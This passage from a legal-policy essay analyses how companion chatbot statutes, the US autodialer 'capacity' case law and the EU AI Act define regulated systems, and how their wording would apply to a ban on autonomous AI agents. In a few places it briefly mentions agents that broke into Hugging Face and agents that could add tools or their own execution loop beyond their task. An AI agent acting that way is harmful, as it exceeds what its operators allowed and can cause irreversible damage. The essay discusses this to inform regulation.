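The states differ most clearly on the general chatbot with memory. It can remember a user's divorce and discuss it for weeks, which gives it two of the features in New York's definition. It normally writes only in reply to the user, so it lacks another feature, asking unprompted questions. But a court might decide that a reply ending with a question about how the user is coping goes, in the statute's words, "beyond a direct response" to the prompt.

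In California, a chatbot can qualify as a companion chatbot without asking unprompted questions. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that it also need not be intended for companionship if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. They expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The committee's staff name ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can be companion chatbots.

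Switching off a chatbot's memory should take it out of New York's definition, unless "prior interactions" includes earlier messages in the same conversation. Knobbe Martens points out that the law doesn't define the phrase. The statute refers to "prior interactions or user sessions", and courts usually try to give each term its own meaning, which supports the broader reading. But that reading would make the memory requirement almost useless for telling products apart.

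California's definition is ambiguous because the phrase "including by" comes before the ability to sustain a relationship. Lawyers generally treat that ability as a requirement. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026), for example, puts chatbots that do not sustain a relationship across interactions outside the law. But "including" often introduces examples, and if the ability is only an example, one long and comforting conversation could be enough to bring a chatbot under the law. The law's exemption for voice assistants gives this reading some support. It exempts a stand-alone speaker only if the speaker does not sustain a relationship across interactions, and such a speaker would not need an exemption if sustaining a relationship were always required. This argument isn't decisive, because legislators often add unnecessary exemptions to reassure an industry.

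Even if the ability is required, California's second companion law, known as Adam's Law, suggests that a chatbot still has it when its memory is switched off. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026, and it keeps SB 243's definition. From July 2027, operators that admit children must by default disable what the law calls persistent conversational memory, and only a parent can change the setting (GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text). If disabling the memory took a chatbot out of the definition, an operator that obeyed this rule would escape the rest of the law. A court would probably avoid that result by counting a memory that somebody can switch back on. That reading wouldn't cover a chatbot that its developer built with no memory.

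### Three features joined by "and" or "or"

New York's list has "and" before its last item, so on the ordinary reading the law covers only chatbots that have all three features, which is one of eight possible combinations. With "or", it would cover seven, leaving out only chatbots with none of the features. Florida narrowed its telemarketing law in 2023 by replacing an "or" with "and".

A drafter could instead require any two of the three features, which would cover four combinations. The law would still cover the companion app if its vendor removed one feature, but it would also cover the general chatbot with memory if its developer designed it to simulate a relationship.

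The same choice would arise in a ban on agents. Suppose a legislature lists an execution loop, persistent memory and the power to pay without a person's approval. The invoice products compared earlier would fare like this:

| Product | Features present | "And" | Any two | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window that remembers customers | Memory | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Loop with memory, a person approves each payment | Loop, memory | Legal | Banned | Banned |
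| Loop with memory, pays without asking | All three | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| The same product with its memory deleted | Loop, unapproved payment | Legal | Banned | Banned |

Joining the features with "and" classifies the first three products correctly but wrongly permits the last, which can still spend the company's money unattended. Requiring any two features would ban that product, but also the supervised one. No rule that only counts features classifies all four products correctly, because the features are not equally important. A drafter who mainly wants to prevent unapproved payments should make unapproved payment a required element of the definition and treat the other features as evidence at most.

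The wording of each feature matters as much as the word that joins them. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, list bills in several states that follow New York's model. All except those in Virginia and Tennessee count only unprompted questions that are emotion-based. Without that limit, a chatbot arguably meets this part of the definition by offering to turn its answer into a table. Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have dropped the features altogether and cover any publicly accessible AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. This definition is easy to apply, but it is very broad, which is tolerable for a duty to display a notice but would make it a poor model for a ban.

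### Exclusions for ordinary products

Both states list products that their main definition does not cover. New York excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service or solely for internal purposes. It also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. California excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, certain kinds of productivity and research, or technical assistance. It also excludes some video game characters and the voice assistants already mentioned. Adam's Law adds exclusions for colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and for employers that offer one only to their staff.

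California's law relies on its list of exclusions more than New York's does. A customer-service bot that remembers a caller's last complaint and replies sympathetically fits much of California's main definition. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned, before Newsom signed SB 243, that the definition could cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. The same bot would fall outside New York's main definition even without an exclusion, because it doesn't ask about the caller's feelings unprompted. If New York's criteria were joined by "or" instead of "and", the bot's memory would satisfy them, and its status would depend on its design and on the exclusion.

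It can be unclear whether a chatbot falls within an exclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that a chatbot may do customer support and also answer general questions, and that many proposals do not settle whether it is still "used for customer service". California's exclusion is strict because it includes the word "only". If a shop's bot built on a general model spent an evening discussing a customer's loneliness, a court would have to decide whether the shop's purpose or the customer's use determines what the bot is for. The video game exclusion is stricter still, because it applies only if the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. The developer of a game character that runs on a language model would have to show that no player could get it to do any of these.

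The word "primarily" makes New York's test more lenient toward general chatbots, because their vendors can present them as tools for work. But the test includes marketing, so a vendor's other statements count too. The committee's analysis cites an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". A prosecutor could use that remark much as California used Tesla's advertisements.

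*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety rules to exempt some key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that all but one of a group of new bills exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could benefit Meta and Google. A teenager can form the same attachment to a chatbot inside a social network as to one in a separate app, so this exclusion does nothing to correct overbreadth.

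Exclusions based on use make some sense in companion chatbot laws, because people are unlikely to become emotionally attached to a bot that only handles returns. They would work less well in a ban on agents, because a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and change account details may be just as able to cause harm as one sold for another purpose. An exemption for systems with read-only tools would suit agents better.

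### Removing a feature

The obvious way for a vendor to avoid New York's definition is to stop its companion app from asking unprompted questions. The app could keep its memory, affectionate persona and nightly conversations, and wait for the user to write first. Or it could message first with statements instead of questions. "I've been thinking about your interview" invites the same reply as asking how the interview went, but it isn't a question. The state could argue that it is one in substance, though the statute's wording would favor the vendor.

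Neither change would matter in California, because the app could still meet social needs. To avoid the law there, the vendor would have to remove the app's memory, and perhaps its human-like manner, which would ruin the product. This suggests that a list of defining features should use those a dangerous product can't do without. Unprompted questions are a poor choice for companion apps, and memory is a better one. Memory works less well for agents, because a customer's database can hold an agent's notes.

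A vendor may also try to argue that stored information does not count as memory. The definition in Adam's Law became narrower in the legislature. The June 25 version covered the use of "information or analysis" from earlier conversations. The final text covers the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations" and excludes information necessary to enable user preferences, identify the user, keep a child safe or maintain a device's configuration. New York, by contrast, lists user preferences as part of what a companion retains. A vendor in California might therefore store a line saying that a child prefers to talk about her parents' separation and call it a preference. For users aged 16 and over, saved chats that the user can choose to continue do not count unless the operator uses them to build "durable profiles". An inspector would have to check how the product uses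 stored information in later conversations, as well as where it keeps that information.

There is little evidence so far of how hard companies will try to avoid falling under the definition. A crisis protocol and an occasional notice cost much less than redesigning a product, so a company may prefer to comply even if it thinks the definition doesn't apply. Adam's Law will be a better test from July 2027, when it will also limit children to two hours of chatting a day by default. Penalties reach $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

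### Amendments and lawsuits

By early October 2026, no court or enforcement agency appears to have decided a dispute over either definition. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation. SB 243 lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, so a private lawsuit may produce the first ruling. Changes to the law have focused on operators' duties. Adam's Law did not change the definition, and neither would SB 300, a bill to amend SB 243's duties that was before an Assembly committee in July (LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026)).

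California came close to a ban in 2025. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Gluck and Fryc group its definition of a companion with New York's, so the bill combined a definition based on features with a prohibition based on capability. Newsom vetoed it, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". The objection has some force, because most language models can produce harmful text with enough prompting, and an operator could hardly call that unforeseeable. Supporters could answer that an operator unable to prevent such replies should not be serving children. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a similar list of behaviors. An auditor can assess those measures without proving that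 a chatbot is incapable of the behaviors.

New York may be moving toward banning certain features of companion chatbots. The committee's analysis mentions a recently passed New York bill that builds on AB 1064. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the bill concerns "prohibiting artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe for minors". A legislature could treat agents the same way, by prohibiting payments without approval while allowing the rest of the product.

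Lawsuits over chatbots have mostly relied on laws other than companion chatbot statutes. After a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide, a judge allowed his family's product liability case against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, to proceed, and the case later settled. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the same company because one of its characters had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a false license number. The state is suing under its Medical Practice Act, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026), so it has to prove what the chatbot claimed to be but doesn't have to prove that it is a companion chatbot.

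## The American autodialer law and the word capacity

Courts have had few chances so far to interpret "capable" in California's companion chatbot law, but they argued for years over the similar word "capacity" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1991 to reduce nuisance calls. The act prohibits using an autodialer to call a cell phone, a hospital room or an emergency line without the consent of the person called. The U.S. Code's *47 U.S.C. § 227 Restrictions On Use of Telephone Equipment* (2023) defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" both to dial telephone numbers and to "store or produce" them "using a random or sequential number generator".

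A number generator makes up telephone numbers, either at random or in sequence, such as 555-0100 and then 555-0101, so it can reach numbers that their owners never gave out. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), Congress feared that equipment with such generators would block emergency lines and tie up every line of a business whose numbers ran in sequence. Most cell phone companies also charged customers for incoming calls at the time.

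Companies fought over the definition because so much money depended on it. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that the total is not capped. A company that sends one unwanted text to each of 100,000 people risks $50 million to $150 million if its equipment is an autodialer, and nothing under this rule if it isn't. Plaintiffs filed more than 4,000 complaints under the act in 2017, according to Ropes & Gray's *D.C. Circuit Rolls Back the FCC's Expansive Order Targeting Telephone Marketing* (2018).

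### Potential capacity and the smartphone

Businesses asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, to confirm that "capacity" meant what equipment could do at the time of the call. The FCC refused in a 2015 order that answered 21 petitions and passed by three votes to two (Kelley Drye's *A First Look at the FCC’s 2015 TCPA Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015)). The FCC ruled that capacity included a device's "potential functionalities", even those that required new software. The potential had to be more than theoretical, so a rotary-dial phone would not count, because turning it into an autodialer would take extreme changes.

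The FCC had practical reasons for this. A caller whose system had several modes could claim to have used a lawful one, and the person called would have trouble proving otherwise. The order also covered systems that combined equipment from separate companies, so a caller could not avoid the law by having one firm store the numbers and another dial them.

In March 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's reading in *ACA International v. FCC*. The court reasoned that anyone can add autodialing to an ordinary smartphone by downloading an app, so if capacity includes whatever an app could add, every smartphone is an autodialer. The FCC also thought it irrelevant whether a caller had used the autodialing function for a particular call. Someone who got a new acquaintance's number from a friend and texted a party invitation would therefore break federal law, and inviting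 ten such people would cost at least $5,000. The FCC had pointed out that nobody seemed to be suing over calls like these, but the court would not uphold a reading that made most American adults potential violators.

The judges thought that the choice between present and potential capacity mattered less than how much work it would take to turn the equipment into an autodialer. They contrasted "the simple flipping of a switch" with rebuilding the equipment from top to bottom. They also pointed to another solution, reading the word "using" more narrowly so that a call would be illegal only if the caller had used the autodialing function to make it. The court left that question open because none of the challengers had raised it.

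Other appeals courts then had to choose a reading. In *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc* (2018), a lower court had awarded Araceli King $229,500, or $1,500 for each of 153 calls meant for another customer. The Second Circuit canceled the award. It held that capacity meant the functions a device could perform without changes to its hardware or software, including any that someone could turn on with the equivalent of a switch.

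The Third Circuit also required present capacity. The plaintiff in that case had received about 27,800 texts from Yahoo because the previous owner of his number had signed up for them. He lost because his experts could not show that Yahoo's system generated random or sequential numbers. Three months later the Ninth Circuit declined to follow that decision, according to the compliance guide *What Is an Autodialer*. The Ninth Circuit held that equipment qualified as an autodialer if it could store numbers and dial them automatically, even without a number generator.

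### Facebook's login texts

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in a case about security messages. Facebook texted users when someone tried to log in to their accounts from an unfamiliar device. Noah Duguid received these texts although he had never had a Facebook account, possibly because his number had once belonged to someone who had one. He could not stop the texts, so he sued. Facebook's system stored phone numbers and texted them automatically, but it did not generate the numbers.

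The result depended on whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". Duguid argued that it applied only to "produce", because it is odd to speak of storing something with a generator. The Court applied it to both verbs. It compared the definition to a teacher's rule that students must not "complete or check" homework using online help sites, which nobody would read as a ban on completing homework. All nine justices ruled for Facebook, but Justice Alito objected to relying so heavily on grammar. He thought people understand the homework rule because they know what teachers want. His counterexample was a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet", where the last phrase plainly applies only to giraffes. A drafter can avoid the dispute by repeating the condition after each verb.

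The Court also argued that Duguid's reading would cover virtually all modern cell phones, since they store and dial numbers. Duguid replied that an ordinary phone needs a person to operate it. The Court answered that every device needs some human intervention, if only to set up an automatic reply or start a program, and it declined to decide "how much automation is too much". A ban on autonomous agents would require courts to decide this unless the legislature set the limit.

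The ruling moved the definition toward an architecture test. The Court described the statute as specifying both what an autodialer must do and how it must do it, and the second part refers to a component that an inspector can look for. But the holding requires only the "capacity" to use a number generator. The Court did not settle whether that includes a generator that someone could install later, so it left the D.C. Circuit's smartphone problem unresolved.

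### Calls from a list

After the ruling, a company could text everyone on a stored list without using an autodialer, even if it had bought the list and nobody on it had agreed to hear from the company. Duguid had warned of a "torrent of robocalls" and called number generators a "senescent technology", or one going out of date. The Court replied that only Congress could update the definition, and that a separate ban on calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice remained in force. That ban depends on what the recipient hears, regardless of the equipment used. In 2024 the FCC confirmed that it covers AI-generated voices.

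Americans received about 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 50.3 billion in 2022, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2023), so the available figures don't show a surge. But these totals are weak evidence of the ruling's effect, because they don't separate calls by the equipment used, and many robocalls play a recording, which the ruling did not make legal.

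Later decisions show the ruling's effect on lawsuits more clearly than any count of cases does. Levenson (2021) predicted in *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* that the ruling would significantly reduce class actions. Plaintiffs tried to get around it by citing one of the Court's footnotes, which suggested that an autodialer might use a random number generator to decide the order in which to call numbers on an existing list. Almost every programming language can produce random numbers, so this argument could have brought many systems back under the law. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* in 2022, holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves.

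In the same year, the Third Circuit adopted the solution that the D.C. Circuit had left open. *Elizabeth Panzarella v. Navient Solutions Inc* concerned a student loan company that had called a borrower's relatives. The company won because it had not used random or sequential number generation to make those calls, regardless of what its equipment could do. The court didn't decide whether the equipment was an autodialer. The ruling in effect turned the capability test into a behavior test. The table compares the three readings, assuming in each that an autodialer must have a number generator.

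| Equipment | Potential capacity (FCC, 2015) | Current functions (Second Circuit, 2018) | Function used for the call (Third Circuit, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialer that makes up numbers and calls them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same dialer calling from a list, with its generator switched off | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Smartphone without an autodialing app | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
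| Rotary-dial phone | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Some callers had people do the dialing to stay outside the definition. Weeks after the D.C. Circuit's decision, a federal court in Nevada held that a "Manual Clicker Application", in which a person clicks on each recipient to dial, was not an autodialer (The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall Ruling* (2018)).

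### Florida's "or" and "and"

Florida had long restricted sales calls that involved "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". Businesses paid little attention because the state rarely enforced the restriction, according to Mac Murray & Shuster's *Adopted Florida Bill Would Create TCPA-Like Compliance Nightmare*. On July 1, 2021, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, a new Florida act took effect that let people sue for up to $1,500 for each such call (Morrison Foerster's *TCPA-Like Florida Law Takes Effect* (2021)).

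The word "or" then became important. Plaintiffs persuaded courts, at an early stage of their cases, that the law covered systems that chose whom to call but did not dial, as The National Law Review's *Florida Dials Back State’s Mini-TCPA* reports. A spreadsheet that picks out likely buyers for an employee to phone could arguably qualify. In 2023 the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to telephone solicitation* (2023) changed the wording to "selection and dialing":

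| How the caller works | Florida from 2021 ("or") | Florida from 2023 ("and") | Federal autodialer rule after *Duguid* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes up numbers and dials them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software picks people from a purchased list and dials them | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Software picks the people and an employee dials | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
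| An employee picks the people and software dials | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The amendment also limited the rule to unsolicited calls, which exempts most calls to existing customers. Before suing over texts, people must reply "STOP" and give the sender 15 days to comply. As first filed, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 761* (2023) would have copied the federal reference to a random or sequential number generator, but a committee removed it. Florida's definition therefore still covers the automated use of lists, which the federal one misses. It also avoids the argument over capacity, because it applies to the system involved in the call and not to everything that system could do. However, a company can avoid the definition by having a person press the dial button.

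### Capacity after an update

A telephone sold in 1991 kept much the same functions throughout its life, but a software product can gain new ones without its owner doing anything. If a capability test for AI counts only present capacity, inspectors will have to repeat it after every significant update. Counting potential capacity would reduce the need for new inspections, but it could prohibit harmless products, much as the FCC's reading made smartphones count as autodialers. A statute has to specify whether it means present or potential capacity, which California's definition of an autonomous vehicle also left unclear.

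If potential capacity counts, the statute must also specify how much modification to allow for. If a customer can use a menu to turn off the step where the invoice product asks a person to approve each payment, the product can already pay unattended by the Second Circuit's standard, and a ban on unattended payment should probably treat it that way. The chat window that only answers questions about invoices is more like the smartphone, because a customer would have to write a short program with an execution loop and connect it to a bank account before it could pay. Turning a small translation model into a competent invoice agent would take a great deal of further training, which is closer to rebuilding the equipment. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the 2026 legislation on superintelligence leaves a court to decide which of these changes count as easy.

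A drafter could be more precise by listing the kinds of change that count, such as settings, added tools and programs below a certain length, and saying whether further training counts. The list should cover parts from different suppliers, as the FCC's order did, because one company often makes the model and another the scaffold. A limit based on time or cost is simpler, but its effect would change as tools improve. If AI programming tools cut the time needed to add a loop from a week to ten minutes, the chat window could become illegal even though nobody had changed it.

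### Where telephones and AI differ

A number generator is a separate component with one known function, so a manufacturer can usually tell an inspector whether its equipment has one. A model's ability to run an accounts department comes from training rather than from a separate component, and the developer may learn of it only by testing. Test results depend on how the ability is elicited, so even a model's present capacity may be uncertain.

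A poorly drawn definition could also do more harm in a ban on AI agents than in the 1991 act. The act prohibits certain calls but lets anyone own an autodialer, and consent makes the calls legal. An outright ban on agents would make it illegal to build or sell them, so an overbroad definition would do more damage. A definition that is too narrow could also be more dangerous. The gap left by *Duguid* mostly exposes people to unwanted messages, and $500 is reasonable compensation for each. It would be no remedy for irreversible harm caused by an agent, so a legislature might reasonably accept more overbreadth for AI than the D.C. Circuit accepted for telephones.

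The smartphone argument also depends on a person deciding to install the app. An agent with permission to run code and download software could add a tool, or write its own execution loop, while working on an unrelated task. This makes its present capacity harder to distinguish from its potential capacity. A statute limited to present capacity should therefore count anything the system could add to itself with its existing permissions.

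## The EU AI Act and agents it does not define

The American autodialer law went out of date because it defined autodialers by a component that callers could do without. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, names no component and applies to any "AI system", a category that includes AI agents without mentioning them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this as a deliberate choice that spares legislators from updating the definition whenever designs change. The drawback is that the definition covers agents and services alike, so any line between them has to come from other parts of the Act.

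### Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. An AI system runs on machines, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

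The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets a very low minimum and does not mark the point at which a service becomes an agent. *Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph published with the Act, requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the guidelines, a system has this if it produces an output that no person controlled or exactly specified, even if somebody had to type in the input, so only fully manual systems are excluded. A translation tool therefore meets the requirement, as does an agent that works unattended for a week.

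Adaptiveness means that a system learns and changes its behavior while in use. The definition says only that a system "may" do this, so the element excludes no systems. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the definition by deleting a product's memory, although doing so might help it avoid New York's companion chatbot law.

The inference requirement accounts for most of the exclusions from the Act's definition of an AI system. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A nightly backup script is therefore not an AI system, although a careless test for loops would include it. The European Commission also excludes database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

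Other exclusions are harder to apply. The guidelines exclude a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions by rules its programmers wrote, yet they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system. A program that used the same method to find a company's best ten-year plan might fall outside the Act, although the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and his co-authors proposed would cover it if it were capable enough. The guidelines are also inconsistent about architecture. They state that autonomy does not depend on a particular model architecture, but also that classification should rest on each system's "specific architecture and functionality".

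The definition's list of outputs comes closest to separating agents from services. In the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically. An invoice tool that drafts a payment produces content or a recommendation, while one that pays without approval produces a decision. But both kinds of output satisfy the definition, so the difference has no legal effect at this stage.

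The European Commission's help desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so agents need no separate category. It describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

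Such a broad definition is tolerable because the Act imposes no duties in relation to most AI systems. A ban that used the same definition would prohibit translation software.

### Bans based on purpose, use and design

The Act attaches its duties to narrower groups of systems, and only some of those duties apply so far:

| Rule | What brings a system or model under it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
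| Original bans in Article 5 | Purpose or effect, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Generality, with extra duties for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | Interacting with people or generating content | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on sexual imagery | Purpose, or design and capabilities without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Use in a listed area, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
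| High-risk products | Use in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The help desk considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. None of the Article 5 bans covers breaking into a computer, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have been a prohibited practice.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares an agent that screens job applications with one that summarizes meeting notes. They can share an architecture, but the first is high-risk and the second has only transparency duties. The paper classes accounting agents, which can process invoices and trigger payments, as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. An invoice agent that spends a company's money unattended would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules that apply to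 a recruitment tool with no ability to spend.

The newest bans mix several tests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date. A provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not market a general image generator if all of these are true:

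1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
2. Getting that outcome does not take "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

A business that uses the system breaks the rule only if it uses it to make such material.

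A legislature could adapt this structure to agents by replacing the images with unapproved payments. The invoice product that pays without approval would be illegal to sell, because that is its purpose. The version that waits for approval would stay legal if customers could not easily bypass the approval step. The legality of the chat window and the drafting tool would depend on whether adding a short script counts as a significant technical modification. American judges had a similar problem with smartphones and autodialing apps, but under the EU's wording a court would at least have to consider how much work the change takes.

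It would still be harder to apply to agents than to images. An inspector can type a request into an image generator, look at the result and try again. An agent that breaks into a computer once in 100,000 runs may never do so during an inspection, and a court might not consider the break-in reproducible. The preamble also lets providers develop the technical ability to make such images, because the ban concerns marketing and use. A similar ban on agents would probably not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

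### Models with systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the Act uses a capability test. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII.

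Those criteria include agency. Recital 111, another of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, lists a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", along with its training data and number of users. The European Commission's help desk says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

A model's tools belong mostly to the scaffold, and a customer can add more after the Commission has made its decision. The criterion would be easier to apply if it were based on the kinds of tools a developer had trained the model to use, because training records could show this.

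Once a general-purpose AI model is designated as having systemic risk, its provider has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The designation does not prohibit the model. Meeting these duties could reveal a dangerous agent, but the same duties apply to a designated model sold only for translation.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

A compute threshold is popular with legislators because it is cheap to check. One of the 2026 American bills on superintelligence uses one too. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations used in training:

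*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

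which is just under the EU's line.

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware records. If the developer used 10,000 chips that each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training would have taken about 26 days. If the developer was billed for three months of computing, the inspector would have reason to ask why. Unlike tests of conduct or capability, an estimate of computing can be made before training starts, so the developer and the regulator both know early whether the rule will apply.

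The number is only a proxy for what a model can do, however, and the relationship changes as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

*C*(*t*) = 10²⁵ / *k*ᵗ

to reproduce what once took 10²⁵. With a threefold fall each year, the figure after three years is 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³. A model with the abilities that first justified the threshold could then be far below it.

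Nobody knows the rate precisely. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. These rates would have the following effects:

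| Halving time | Fall per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months (image classifiers) | 1.7-fold | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months (language models, slow end) | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months (language models, central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months (language models, fast end) | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²² |

After three years, the slow and fast ends of the range for language models differ by a factor of about 25. Both studies also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning in today's agents, so the rate for agents' abilities may differ.

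The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. However, a model trained years ago with 4 × 10²³ operations is much weaker than one trained today with the same amount, and a lower threshold would treat them alike. Applying the new figure only to models trained after a certain date would avoid this. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as companies spend more on computing, so it can become too broad while still missing capable models trained with fewer operations.

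Article 51 counts only the computation used for training, so it leaves out computation at the time of use. Osogami objected to this omission when Cohen and his co-authors proposed to rely on training resources. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. Even if Article 51 counted these operations, they would amount to one fifty-millionth of the threshold.

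Retraining by another company creates a further gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that, under separate Commission guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Turning a text predictor into a long-term planner might take far less. The Commission's figure isn't legally binding, but a ban on agents that copied it would fail to cover the case that worried Cohen, in which someone adds a little reinforcement learning to a very large imitator.

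### Starting from what the agent does

*AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people before working out its legal classification. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is little help in determining which rules apply. The paper sorts common agents into nine groups by use and shows which laws their actions trigger. Reading someone's email to draft replies, for example, triggers EU rules on confidential communications as well as data protection law. *Mind The Gap* starts instead with the loop and the tool permissions that allow an agent to act.

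The two approaches overlap, because a provider has to read an agent's tool permissions to list what it can do. The paper argues that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, and that an agent used to summarize email should have a connection that only permits reading. An inventory of that agent's possible actions would be short and easy to check. If an agent can run any code it writes, nobody can finish the inventory, so it makes sense to restrict its permissions first.

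Spain's data protection authority has published a rule of thumb that covers both an agent's actions and its access. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the rule is that an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects individuals. The invoice product that pays unattended would break this rule if it read emailed invoices, held personal bank details and paid individuals, while the supervised version would comply. The rule distinguishes the two products better than counting loops and memories does, because each of its elements contributes directly to the danger. A vendor could still split the work between an agent that reads invoices and another that makes payments, so the rule would have to treat connected agents as one system.

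The paper considers whether drift, meaning changes in an agent's behavior after its release, counts as a "substantial modification" under the Act. The Act requires a new assessment after such a modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. According to the paper, choosing among documented tools is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it, but retraining on customers' data may be. The hardest case is an agent that finds new ways to combine its tools, or whose stored memories gradually change how it works.

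In that last case, the provider may be unable to tell real change from ordinary variation between runs. The paper recommends keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules so that somebody can replay what happened. It argues that without these records, a provider of a high-risk agent cannot show that the system still matches the one it assessed, and so cannot meet the Act's requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. It concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully enter the EU market.

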